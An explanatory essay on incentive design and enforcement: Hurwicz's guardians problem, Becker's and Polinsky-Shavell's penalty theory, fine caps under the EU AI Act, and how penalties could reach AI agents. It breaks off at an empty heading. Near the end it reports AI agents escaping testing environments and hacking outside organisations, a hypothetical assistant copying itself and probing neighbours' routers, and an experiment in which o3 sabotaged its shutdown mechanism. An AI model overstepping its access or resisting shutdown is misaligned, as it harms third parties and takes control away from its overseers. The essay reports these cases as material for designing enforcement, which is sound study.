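# Enforcement power and regulatory capture in the design of incentives

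## What an incentive scheme assumes about its enforcer

An incentive scheme attaches rewards or penalties to behaviour so that self-interest leads people to do what its designer wants. Examples include speeding fines, emission charges, auction rules and sales commissions. Economists call the study of such schemes mechanism design. It is a branch of game theory, the mathematics of situations where each person's result depends on what the others choose. Leonid Hurwicz introduced the theory of mechanism design in 1960, according to Smith's *Speed read*, a short guide on the Nobel Prize website. He shared the 2007 Nobel Prize in economics with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, who had extended the theory.

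A mechanism is a set of rules stating what participants may do and what outcome follows from each combination of choices. Its designer is whoever writes the rules. In *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2009) gives the examples of the seller of an asset, who picks the auction format, and the framers of a constitution, who decide how a country will vote. The enforcer is whoever detects violations and imposes penalties. The designer and enforcer may be the same person, but a constitution often has to be enforced after its framers have died. The governed party is the person, company or AI agent that the rules are meant to bind. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps with limited supervision.

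### A small mechanism and its mediator

*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson's (2007) Nobel lecture, gives the example of the sale of a single object. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller, and either $20 or $100 to the buyer. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values, calls off the sale if the seller reports the higher value, and otherwise sets a price halfway between the two.

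It can reward a seller for lying, even though it looks fair. Suppose the object is worth nothing to him. If he says so, he gets $10 from a buyer who values it at $20 and $50 from one who values it at $100, an average of $30. If he claims it is worth $80, he loses the sale to the first buyer but gets $90 from the second, an average of $45. He will therefore lie if he expects the buyer to be honest. This means that honesty by both traders is not a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own. A mechanism is incentive compatible when honest reporting and obedience to the plan together form such an equilibrium.

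The mediator can repair the plan. A trader is eager if the object is worth $0 to him as seller or $100 to her as buyer. Two eager traders still trade at $50. When only one is eager, that trader gets a better price ($20 instead of $10 for the seller, $80 instead of $90 for the buyer), but the mediator allows the sale only five times in six, at random. An eager seller now expects $33.33 whether he is honest or lies, so he gains nothing by lying.

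One time in six, the mediator must block a sale that would have produced a gain, and she must decide when to do so by an honest draw. She must also keep each report secret. A seller who learned that the buyer had admitted to $100 would expect $66.67 from lying and $50 from honesty, so honesty would no longer be the seller's best choice. For the example, Myerson assumes a "trustworthy" mediator and traders who accept her recommendation as long as it leaves them no worse off.

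Pollution rules have a similar structure. Companies know their own clean-up costs and regulators do not, so if regulators were lenient with companies that claimed high costs, every company would claim them. The remedy in *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel*, a summary of the 2007 award, is to induce companies that claim high costs to keep their activity low, which someone then has to enforce. Recent proposals for AI agents also need an enforcer. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), the designer commits to a schedule of payoffs for each action, and *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes subtracting a sanction from an agent's payoff so that the agent does not gain by breaking a rule.

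### The legal game and the true game

Hurwicz (2007) devoted his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, to the enforcer. He remarked that economists had paid much more attention to the information a mechanism requires than to how anyone would carry it out, and that a mechanism no one can carry out "remains a utopia".

He first distinguishes a mechanism from a game. A mechanism lists the moves open to each participant and the physical outcome of every combination of moves. A game adds how much each participant likes each outcome. Legislators can directly change the moves and the outcomes, but not what people want.

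Hurwicz then asks which moves are actually open to people. Legal strategies are the moves that the rules permit. Illegal strategies are any others a participant could actually use, such as keeping false accounts or bribing an official. The legal game contains only legal strategies, while the true game contains every feasible strategy. A designer wants people to play the legal game, but they are actually playing the true game. In an interview with Twin Cities Business Magazine, Hurwicz explained that whoever writes the rules should take into account that "the players will try to cheat".

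*Fundamental theory of institutions* (Myerson, 2009), a lecture in Hurwicz's honour, uses chess as an illustration. Either player can reach across the board and grab the other's king at any moment. Players refrain because doing so would damage their reputation outside the game, a penalty that is not in the rules of chess.

Hurwicz uses this distinction to answer an argument he had sometimes heard, that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself because by definition nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it. The definition compares a player's strategy only with the other strategies in the model. If the model contains only legal strategies, equilibrium means only that no player gains by switching alone to another legal strategy. The repaired sale is an equilibrium in this restricted sense. Neither trader gains by misreporting, but the seller might still gain by taking the money and keeping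 the object.

Someone also has to bring about an equilibrium's outcomes. Hurwicz's example is Social Security, where officials have to verify who is entitled to a payment, calculate the amount, and collect the funds. He called this "genuine implementation" to distinguish it from the narrower usage of theorists such as Maskin, who ask whether a mechanism's predicted outcomes match the desired ones.

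Hurwicz considers enforcement successful if the outcomes of the true game make illegal strategies less attractive than legal ones. A strong version requires every illegal strategy to be worse than some legal one, whatever the other players do. He thinks this is too demanding, because a person who normally obeys the law may find no advantage in obeying it once everyone else is breaking it.

### The enforcement condition

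To put numbers on "less attractive", one needs a probability and a penalty. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, took as a first approximation that what deters an offender is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size, so that a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine counts as $100. That product is the expected penalty. The enforcement condition is the requirement that the expected penalty be at least as large as the gain from breaking the rule:

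probability of punishment × penalty ≥ gain

The following example, with invented figures, is used from here on. A factory can save 100 by dumping waste that the rules require it to treat. The enforcer detects and punishes dumping with probability 0.4, and the penalty is 400. The expected penalty is 0.4 × 400 = 160, which exceeds the 100 saved, so it deters dumping. A factory that dumped would gain 100 six times in ten and lose 300 four times in ten, an average loss of 60. With the other figures unchanged, the factory would break even if the penalty fell to 250 or the probability fell to 0.25.

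The calculation assumes that the factory keeps its gain even when it is caught. Stigler, whose theory owed much to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), quotes a formula from Becker that makes the same assumption. If the enforcer also takes back the gain of 100, a penalty of 150 is enough. The calculation also assumes that the owner judges a gamble by its average result. The penalty needed would be smaller for a cautious owner and larger for a reckless one.

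The same figures show why Hurwicz hesitated over his strong definition. Suppose the probability of catching a culprit is 0.4 when other factories obey, but falls to 0.2 when many dump because there are too few inspectors to keep up. Widespread dumping would then reduce the expected penalty to 80 and make dumping profitable. Both general obedience and general dumping would therefore sustain themselves.

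Myerson therefore proposed a weaker test, under which rules are enforceable if nobody gains by breaking them while everybody else keeps them. Formally, for each participant *i*, for any legal strategies c₋ᵢ of the others and any illegal strategy dᵢ, there must be a legal strategy cᵢ that brings *i* a higher payoff U:

Uᵢ(c₋ᵢ, cᵢ) > Uᵢ(c₋ᵢ, dᵢ)

The factory rule passes this test but fails the strong one. This matters to a designer because a rise in violations can lower the probability of punishment, which everyone else's obedience depends on. An enforcer who waits for violations to level off may therefore find that they do so at a high rate.

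On the weaker test, the same society can sustain many different sets of rules, and Myerson regards this as realistic. A constitution is writing on parchment, and anyone could write another. They are deterred because other people would treat it as treason, which those people would do only because they share a belief about which document counts. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a point of agreement a focal point, which people settle on because each expects the others to. The same schedule of penalties can therefore work in one country and fail in another where people expect something different of their neighbours.

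### Who guards the guardians

So far we have assumed that inspectors do their job. But Stigler pointed out that an agency, rather than "society", enforces a law, and the agency needs incentives as well as a mandate. Enforcers can also use illegal strategies. The Roman satirist Juvenal, writing about guards set over wives, asked who would guard the guards, and Hurwicz took his title from the line. If a second guardian has to watch the first, a third has to watch the second, and so on. Hurwicz observed that enforcement would seem to be impossible, "since an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

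He did not accept that. Citing what he called casual empiricism, he noted that people do follow many rules, though imperfectly, so the regress must stop somewhere. He suggested several places where it could stop, each of which depends on something a designer can check.

Some punishments work without a guard present. Devices in parking lots slash the tyres of drivers who leave by an unauthorised exit, and some tribes in Washington State used to leave a culprit on an island too far out to swim from. Hurwicz ranked such methods as perhaps the least important of his answers. They suit physical violations, and somebody must still install and maintain any device, and must not switch it off as a favour to a friend.

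Hurwicz put more weight on "intervenors", his term for guardians who sympathise with the rules and whose ethics rule out corruption. An intervenor must also have the power, money, charisma or standing to discourage misconduct by guardians lower down. He thought such people were rare but did exist, and that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them. A scheme that relies on intervenors therefore depends on the appointments process, which its designer should examine first.

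Elections can make officials enforce the law even when those officials are corrupt. Suppose that both the inspectors and their supervisors are corrupt, but the supervisors are elected. The citizens whom the law protects have a reason to vote corrupt supervisors out, and the power to do it, so the supervisors have a reason to discipline the inspectors. The chain of guardians can end with the voters because they are the people being protected. For this to work, elections must be free, and voters must learn of the corruption and care enough to act on it. Hurwicz speaks of an "aroused public", which seems more likely when a river is poisoned than when a gas meter is badly calibrated.

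Ambition can have a similar effect. In one agency that Hurwicz describes, members took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage on to theirs. More layers of supervision would only have added more people taking a share. Unelected higher judicial officials broke up the arrangement with a sting operation that advanced their careers and protected them from possible blame. This solution depends on someone outside the chain of payments who gains more by exposing it than by joining it.

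Guards can also watch each other in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Three guards are then enough, provided that being watched makes a guard behave honestly. Hurwicz states this condition, and the arrangement depends heavily on it, because the three guards could agree to split the treasure.

These replies show that the regress can stop. According to Hurwicz, whether it does in a particular society depends on the goal of the rules and on what people there think of the likely results. He gives Prohibition as an example of a law that the authorities never effectively enforced.

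### What keeps the circle honest

Myerson asked why the members of the circle would not abuse their positions. His answer starts from a 1974 article by Becker and Stigler and applies the enforcement condition to an official. The future rewards she would forfeit if discovered must be at least as large as the profit from abusing her power, divided by the probability of discovery. If abuse would bring her 50 and the chance of discovery is 0.1, she must have at least 500 to lose. Powerful officials will therefore tend to be a very well-rewarded elite. Myerson even counts the people who expect to hold office under a constitution as an essential part of it, so in his view the Founding Fathers mattered to the American constitution as much as its text did.

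Rewards this large give an official's superiors a reason to cheat. Becker and Stigler proposed that a candidate pay for the office in advance, as a bond that she gets back on retirement if no evidence of wrongdoing has come to light. But then the leader who controls appointments profits by convicting an honest official and selling her post again. Economists call this a commitment problem, because the leader promises to return the bond but will no longer want to when she retires. An official who foresees this has little reason to stay honest.

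Myerson models the difficulty with a ruler and a provincial governor. The ruler cannot see whether the governor is corrupt, only the crises in her province, which corruption makes more frequent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest governor expects one crisis a year, a corrupt one expects three, and corruption brings in 10 a year. Each crisis must then reduce the future rewards the ruler owes the governor by 10 ÷ (3 − 1) = 5, so that she expects to lose as much from corruption as she gains.

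She can also rebel. If rebellion is worth 20 to her, the ruler must never let his debt to her fall below 20, and since each crisis takes off 5, he has to keep it at 25 or more between crises. Suppose he owes her 28 and a crisis strikes. The debt should fall to 23, which is less than the 25 he must maintain. The best plan is to hold a lottery at court, where she cannot rebel. With probability 23/25 the ruler reinstates her at 25, and otherwise he dismisses her with nothing, so on average she is left with 23, as the penalty requires. But dismissing her lets him sell the office to someone new, so without witnesses to the lottery he would always dismiss her.

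The witnesses are the other high officials, on whom the ruler's power depends. If they see him cheat one of them, they stop believing his promises to the rest and begin to misuse their offices or rebel. Myerson thinks this is why rulers throughout history have kept courts and councils. The group has to be small enough to hear a case together, because monitoring a colleague includes monitoring how well that colleague monitors others, and no one can follow such a chain through a large organisation.

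Myerson's explanation of why enforcers keep their promises to one another is persuasive, although he supports it with historical examples rather than a test. The members of the inner circle protect their own privileges, but nothing in the model obliges them to enforce rules that benefit people outside it. A designer can still ask who would notice if the enforcer's superior broke a promise to the enforcer, and what those people would lose by letting it pass.

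### How the condition can fail

In the base case the factory obeys because 160 is more than 100, and both figures depend on what particular people do. The inspectors may miss most of the dumping, or take bribes and report nothing. The law may cap the fine, or the factory may have too little money to pay it. The enforcer may threaten to close the plant and then back down because a whole town works there. If the owners persuade the legislature to permit dumping, the enforcer can no longer punish it. They can also move the plant to a country with a weaker rule. And some governed parties have enough money, force or skill to defy the enforcer whatever the law says, which is known as de facto power.

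## Setting penalties when detection is uncertain and fines are capped

An enforcer who catches fewer violators can keep the expected penalty the same by raising the fine. This saves money, because detection requires inspectors, laboratories and courts, while a large fine costs little more to collect than a small one. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker concluded that if offenders judge a gamble by its average result, the cheapest policy is to impose a very large fine very rarely.

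### Becker's case for large, rare fines

Becker adds up what offences cost society:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O

Here O is the number of offences, D is the harm they do minus what offenders gain, and C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The probability of conviction is p and the punishment is f. The last term is the loss to society from punishment. For a fine, b is about zero, because somebody else receives what the offender pays. For prison, b is greater than one, because the public pays for guards and buildings on top of what the prisoner suffers.

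Suppose offenders respond only to the expected penalty, pf. Halving p and doubling f leaves pf unchanged, so the number of offences, the harm and the cost of punishment all stay the same, and only C falls. The same step can be repeated, so p should fall towards zero while f rises. In the factory example, a detection probability of 0.04 and a penalty of 4,000 would deter dumping as well as the original figures, since 0.04 × 4,000 is still 160, and the enforcer would need far fewer inspectors.

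*Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) initially sets the fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection, a formula that goes back to Jeremy Bentham. If an act does $1,000 of harm and the enforcer detects it 25% of the time, the fine should be $4,000, so that the offender expects to pay $1,000. Becker's step then raises the fine to $10,000 and cuts detection to 10%, which keeps the expected fine at $1,000.

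Bentham's formula has a different aim from the enforcement condition. Under the formula, the factory's penalty of 400 is right if dumping does harm of 160. A factory facing treatment costs of 200 would then dump and risk the fine, and economists who use the formula approve, because treatment would cost more than the damage it prevents. Stigler doubted that offenders' gains deserve this weight, and asked what evidence there was that society values the satisfaction someone gets from murder or arson. A designer should set the penalty by the largest gain any factory could make if the aim is to stop all dumping, and by the harm if the aim is only to make dumpers pay for the damage.

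### When the fine reaches a ceiling

Becker's argument holds only until the fine reaches its maximum, which either a statute or the violator's wealth may set. A party is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the penalty, a problem Steven Shavell analyzed in a 1986 article. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, include the wealth limit in their basic model. A fine cannot exceed the offender's wealth, so if that wealth is less than the harm, the fine deters too little even when detection is certain.

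Suppose the factory can pay at most 200. The expected penalty is 0.4 × 200 = 80, which is less than the 100 it saves by dumping, so it dumps. To raise the expected penalty to 100, the enforcer must increase the probability of detection to 0.5. In general, this probability must be at least the gain from dumping divided by the maximum fine. A maximum of 125 would require a probability of 0.8, and with a maximum below 100 no amount of inspection is enough. A bribe has the same effect as a lower maximum, since a factory that can pay an inspector 200 to waive a fine of 400 also expects to lose only 80.

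Whether confiscation helps depends on what caps the penalty. If a statute limits the fine to 200 but also lets the enforcer confiscate the 100 saved, a factory that is caught loses 300. Its expected loss is 0.4 × 300 = 120, which exceeds the 100 saved and is enough to deter it. If the factory owns only 200, the power to confiscate adds nothing because the fine can already take everything it owns.

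A factory may also pretend to be poor by moving its assets to a related company or an offshore account. The dictionary survey *law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) describes a remedy in which the enforcer audits some of those who say they cannot pay, and sets the fine for lying at the original fine divided by the probability of an audit. If the original fine is 400 and the enforcer audits half of these claims, the fine for a false claim should be 800. Lying then costs 400 on average, the same as paying the original fine. This removes a rich company's gain from posing as poor, but it doesn't make a company that really has nothing any easier to deter.

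### Cautious offenders and costly punishments

A very large fine may be a bad idea if violators dislike risk, even when they can pay it. For example, a factory owner might have wealth of 500, stand to gain 100 from a violation, and value money by its square root, so that each extra unit means less to him than the one before. If the probability of detection is 0.4, a penalty of about 233 is enough to deter him, compared with 250 for an owner who cares only about the average outcome. If the probability is 0.2, it takes about 409 to deter the first owner and 500 to deter the second.

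For the cautious owner, the expected fine at the break-even point falls from 93 to 82 as detection becomes rarer. An owner who breaks the rule anyway is no better off, because the extra risk offsets the lower expected fine, but the public collects less money. Polinsky and Shavell showed in 1979 that this loss can outweigh the saving on inspection, and the best fine is then below the maximum.

The objection is strongest when the law fines everyone who causes harm, including people for whom causing it was worthwhile, and weaker when the law fines only those who break a reasonable rule. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if everyone obeys such a rule and the enforcer makes no mistakes, nobody pays the fine, so nobody bears the risk. A high fine then does society little harm, however cautious people are.

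Punishment can also be expensive to carry out. Polinsky and Shavell would add the enforcer's cost of collecting a fine to the fine itself. With harm of 160, a detection probability of 0.4 and a collection cost of 50, the fine rises from 400 to 450. The violator then expects to pay 180, which covers the harm of 160 and the enforcer's expected collection cost of 20.

Prison costs much more than fines, so they recommend using fines until the offender's wealth runs out, and adding prison only if it prevents enough harm to justify the cost. Longer sentences are also a poor substitute for detection if the first year in prison is the worst, or if offenders care little about the distant future. In either case, doubling the sentence less than doubles the deterrent, so an enforcer who also halved the chance of detection would end up with more crime and more prisoners.

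Harsher penalties can also make punishment less likely. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh. If doubling the factory's penalty to 800 made courts reluctant enough to lower the probability of punishment from 0.4 to 0.1, the expected penalty would drop from 160 to 80, and dumping would be profitable. Similarly, an enforcer may waive a fine because many people depend on the company that would pay it.

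### Punishing the innocent

So far a factory that treats its waste has had nothing to fear. Suppose instead that the enforcer wrongly punishes compliant factories with probability 0.2. A factory that dumps still expects to lose 160, but one that obeys now expects to lose 0.2 × 400 = 80. Only the difference discourages dumping:

(0.4 − 0.2) × 400 = 80

This is less than the 100 saved, so the rule fails, even though the enforcer catches as many dumpers as before and fines them just as heavily. Stigler had made the same point about crime in general, arguing that convicting innocent people encourages crime because it reduces what a person gains by staying innocent.

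The economist Ivan Png (1986) separated the two kinds of error. Let p be the probability that the enforcer investigates a factory, a the share of guilty factories it wrongly clears, and c the share of innocent ones it wrongly convicts. A factory with gain g then breaks the rule if

g > p × (1 − a − c) × f

Either error weakens deterrence by the same amount. The figures above would arise, for example, if the enforcer investigated half of all factories and, among those, cleared 20% of the dumpers and convicted 40% of the compliant ones. That gives 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) × 400 = 80.

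The enforcer could raise the penalty to 500, which would bring the deterrent back to 100. But a factory that obeys would then expect to lose 100 in wrongful fines, on top of the 100 it spends on treatment. Some honest owners would close their factories or never open them. More investigation has the same drawback, because it exposes more innocent factories to an unreliable procedure. Better evidence strengthens the deterrent while protecting innocent factories. If improved laboratory tests cut wrongful convictions from 40% to 10% of the innocent factories investigated, the deterrent rises to 0.5 × 0.7 × 400 = 140, and an innocent factory's expected loss falls from 80 to 20.

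Mistakes also bring back the problem of risk, since cautious people who obey the rule now face a chance of a ruinous fine. They may also overspend on precautions to avoid looking guilty. Both are reasons to keep fines moderate where guilt is hard to establish.

### Leaving a reason not to do worse

An offender often chooses between a bad act and a worse one. Marginal deterrence means discouraging the worse one, which requires the expected penalty to rise with the harm. In Stigler's example, a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. If every offence carries the maximum penalty, as Becker's argument recommends, someone who has decided to offend has no reason to limit the harm.

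A second factory, with higher treatment costs, could save 180 by dumping a little waste or 250 by dumping a lot. If both offences carry a penalty of 400, it expects to pay 160 either way. That leaves it a gain of 20 from the small offence and 90 from the large one, so it dumps a lot. With a penalty of 700 for the large offence, it would expect to pay 280 for dumping a lot, so it would choose the small offence instead.

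But if 400 is the ceiling, the enforcer can create a gap only by lowering the penalty for small offences. To make the small offence at least as attractive as the large one, that penalty must fall to 225 or less. The expected penalty for dumping a little is then at most 90, so the original factory, which saves 100 by dumping and had been obeying, starts to dump. Polinsky and Shavell, who cite Stigler's work and a 1994 article by Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png, make the general point that a schedule steep enough to discourage the worst acts may be too lenient on the mild ones.

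When fines are capped, the enforcer can deter more serious violations by making them more likely to be detected. If it catches large-scale dumping with probability 0.6, the second factory expects to pay 240 for it and is left with 10, less than the 20 it gets from dumping a little. The original factory still faces 160 and obeys. Similarly, police can put more effort into finding kidnappers who kill their victims than those who release them.

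That is possible only when the enforcer can direct its effort at a particular offence. An inspector on a routine visit, or a police officer at the roadside, is roughly equally likely to notice many kinds of violation, so the fine must rise with the harm instead, until it reaches the ceiling. With a detection probability of 0.4 and a ceiling of 400, Bentham's formula gives graduated fines for harms up to 160. All more harmful offences carry the same fine, so the ceiling removes marginal deterrence among them.

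### Evidence on certainty and severity

Becker cited two studies from the 1960s, by Smigel and Ehrlich, that bear on whether violators respond more to the chance of punishment or to its size. The studies covered seven serious crimes across American states. Crime was lower where punishment was more likely or more severe, and likelihood usually had the larger effect. In Becker's model this means that offenders like risk, because someone indifferent to risk would respond equally to a 10% rise in either, and a cautious person would respond more to severity.

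These comparisons are weak evidence. Becker measures certainty as convictions per offence, so a state that records its offences more thoroughly will seem to have both more crime and less certain punishment. A crime wave that overwhelms the police would produce the same pattern.

An experiment can avoid the problem by varying enforcement at random. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) analyses one in Denmark with a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

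People whom officials had audited later reported substantially more of the income that only they could declare. Letters threatening an audit also raised reported income, and raised it more when they stated a higher probability of an audit. This is good evidence that people respond to certainty, particularly the certainty they perceive. The experiment does not show whether certainty matters more than severity, because it did not vary the size of the penalty.

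The audits in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* also found that Danes evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that third parties, such as employers, report to the tax authority, and on 37% of self-reported income. Third parties report 95% of all income. People were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of income, so some of the difference may reflect who earns each kind. Still, such a large difference within one country suggests that most Danes comply because the authority already has the figures.

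An increase in detection therefore deters people only once they know about it. Polinsky and Shavell warn that people may take time to notice extra enforcement, which makes it a less valuable investment. The Danish letters suggest that an enforcer can shorten the delay by announcing the probability of an audit. The announcement has to be true, because otherwise people will learn the real probability in the next audit season.

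### Choosing a remedy

When fines are capped, the most direct way to strengthen deterrence is to detect more violations. Detection costs least where someone other than the violator already has the information. A bank can report interest, and a waste contractor can report how many lorryloads it collected. Victims can also provide information. Polinsky and Shavell argue that private lawsuits work well when victims know who injured them, as with a broken contract, and that public inspectors are needed when they do not. A town downstream of several factories, for example, needs inspectors because it may not know which factory polluted its water.

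Rewarding self-reporting lowers the cost of achieving a given level of detection. The enforcer offers a fine slightly below the expected penalty to anyone who comes forward. A factory with a 0.4 chance of being fined 400 faces an expected penalty of 160, so it would rather confess and pay a certain 155, and its incentive to dump barely increases. The enforcer saves the cost of an investigation and learns of the spill while it can still be contained. But self-reporting cannot restore deterrence when the expected penalty is already too low. If fines are capped at 200, the expected penalty is 80, so factories will confess only if the fine for doing so is below 80, and they will still dump to save 100. Rewards for self-reporting suit violations that do more damage the longer they stay hidden, and they work only if the threat of detection is credible.

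When a violator can't afford a fine large enough to match the harm, the enforcer can punish the dangerous act without waiting for the harm to occur. Suppose that storing chemicals in a substandard tank has a one in ten chance of causing a spill that does 1,000 of damage. If detection were certain, the fine for a spill would have to be 1,000, while the fine for using the tank would need to be only 100. A company with assets of 200 could pay the fine for the tank but not the fine for the spill. This approach works where inspectors can check the precaution more easily than they can trace the damage, and where they know roughly how dangerous the act is.

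The kind of bond that Becker and Stigler proposed for officials can also help when a factory would be too poor to pay a penalty later, because the enforcer collects the 400 before the factory opens. The enforcer must be able to refuse a licence to anyone who does not pay, so bonds suit activities with a clear starting point, such as opening a mine. They also shut out honest companies that cannot raise the deposit. Whoever keeps a forfeited bond has the same temptation as the ruler who sells offices, so the body that rules on violations should not receive the money.

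Compulsory insurance replaces a poor defendant with an insurer that can pay. It also deters harm when the insurer can tell which customers are likely to cause it. An insurer that knew which factories were dumping would charge them 160 more, the fine it expected to pay on their behalf, so dumping would lose them money. If it cannot tell them apart, it charges every factory the same premium, and each can keep the 100 it saves by dumping while all of them share the cost of the fines. Insurance therefore suits accidents whose causes an insurer can inspect, such as old tanks or untrained drivers, better than deliberate violations that a company can hide.

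Finally, the law can hold liable whoever the violator acts for. Suppose a large company hires a subcontractor with assets of 50 to get rid of its waste. The expected fine on the subcontractor is at most 0.4 × 50 = 20, and the two can share the 100 they save. A fine of 400 on the company restores the expected penalty of 160 and gives the company a reason to choose its subcontractors carefully and watch them. Polinsky and Shavell recommend this whenever the agent cannot pay, which would include an AI agent with no assets. They add that an employer can only fine or dismiss an employee, which may be too little to control someone who could do great damage, so the threat of prison for the employee may be worth keeping even when the employer can pay in full.

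### The ceiling in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act caps the fines that the European Commission can impose on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform many different tasks, at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

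If the Commission detects and punishes half of all violations, the maximum fine deters gains of up to 0.5 × 3% = 1.5% of turnover, or €150 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. At a detection probability of 0.1, this falls to 0.3%, or €30 million. These sums may be large compared with the cost of publishing a document, but they look small beside what a company might earn by skipping months of safety testing to release a model before its rivals. The cap depends on one year's sales, while an early lead may bring in sales for several years.

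For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the €15 million figure sets the maximum fine. A start-up with sales of €10 million could therefore face a fine larger than its annual revenue, and might be unable to pay it. The Act sets a higher ceiling for banned practices. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives this ceiling as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban on these systems began to apply on 2 December 2026. At a detection probability of 0.5, the 7% ceiling deters gains of up to 3.5% of turnover.

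The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, as Stan notes. A company that earns a large share of its income in Europe could lose far more from exclusion than from a 3% fine, so this power may deter violations that the fine cannot. But exclusion also deprives customers of a product they rely on, which could make the Commission reluctant to use this power.

By early December 2026 the Commission had formally requested information from AI companies, but no fine on a model provider had been reported. Its AI Office sent the first requests in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. According to Mondaq, one set concerned safety, security and outside evaluation of models.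 The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks about compliance. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which should raise the probability of detection at little cost.

The first serious test concerns AI agents that escaped their testing environments and hacked outside organisations. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month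 or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

Whether the Act applies at all is in dispute. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Bloomberg's sources acknowledged that the Act exempts research activities, but said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applies, the probability of punishment for this kind of incident is zero, so the size of the cap on fines doesn't matter.

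Both companies had disclosed the incidents themselves. If the Commission fines them as heavily as it would a company that kept quiet, the next developer with an escaped agent will have less reason to report it, at least where the victim has not noticed. A discount for disclosure would preserve the incentive to report, provided that the Commission has a realistic chance of finding unreported incidents.

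## Making sure a penalty reaches an AI agent

Under the EU AI Act, regulators can fine companies, which have addresses, bank accounts and owners who want to avoid losing money. An AI agent has no body and may own nothing, and its operator can copy, restart or rename it in seconds. Anyone who wants to deter the agent itself must first decide what the penalty should fall on.

### Three possible targets

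*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) lists the sanctions a legal system might use on AI agents: disabling or deregistering them, barring them from certain activities, confiscating their assets, or modifying or destroying them. The effect of each sanction depends on the agent.

A penalty could target a single instance of an agent, which is one running copy of the program with its own task, instructions and memory. Shutting down an instance may deprive it of very little, because many instances stop within minutes anyway, once their task is done.

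The instance and its copies all run the same model, a trained network stored as a large file of numbers called weights. A court could order the developer to retrain or withdraw the model, and no instance under the developer's control would then repeat the offence. But withdrawal would also punish every customer who used the model lawfully. If the developer has published the weights, anyone who holds a copy can keep running the model.

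The remaining target is the operator or the developer, whom the law can already fine. A fine on either takes nothing from the agent unless the operator passes on the loss, for example by cutting the agent's budget.

### Which agent did it

In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine a household in 2030 whose owner lets an AI assistant improve the internet connection. The assistant, a future version of Anthropic's Claude, starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends small open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later FBI agents arrive because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents have long since shut down, and the logs show that the decision came from a build of Claude that nobody claims.

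Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. Thin identity ties an AI's action to a human who can be held responsible for it. Thick identity picks out the agent itself, as a lasting unit with a coherent set of goals, so that a penalty sets back the goals that led to the violation.

Suppose an AI agent runs the factory's waste plant and gains 100, by the measure of whatever goal it pursues, if it dumps the waste. The enforcer still detects dumping with probability 0.4 and imposes a penalty of 400, but the penalty lands on the right agent only half the time:

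0.4 × 0.5 × 400 = 80

This is less than 100, so the rule fails. It would hold if the penalty reached the right agent at least five times in eight, since 0.4 × 0.625 × 400 = 100. If identification cannot improve, the penalty must rise to 500 or the probability of detection to 0.5. Either change also increases the total penalty on innocent agents, because they receive the other half of the penalties.

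Whether a misdirected penalty deters anyone depends on how the agents' goals are related. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, people blame Anna. If Betty does not care about Anna, nothing deters Betty. If both twins are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's offences, or give Betty her assets before a court can take them, so the enforcer must punish both. An enforcer would likewise have to treat a swarm of AI copies as one agent if they share a goal, and as separate agents if each pursues its own.

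It is hard to find out whether a penalty reaches an AI agent. Models from several companies may work on one task. Some instances last for seconds and others for years, and a long-lived agent may receive new weights, instructions and memories until little of the original remains. When an operator copies an agent, it is unclear which copy should inherit its record. Outsiders have to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, because nobody can yet read them reliably from the weights.

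Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. If this holds more widely, deleting one of many copies is a weaker threat than deleting the last one. But the results also shifted with small changes in wording, so they are a weak basis for a schedule of penalties.

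### Fining the operator or developer

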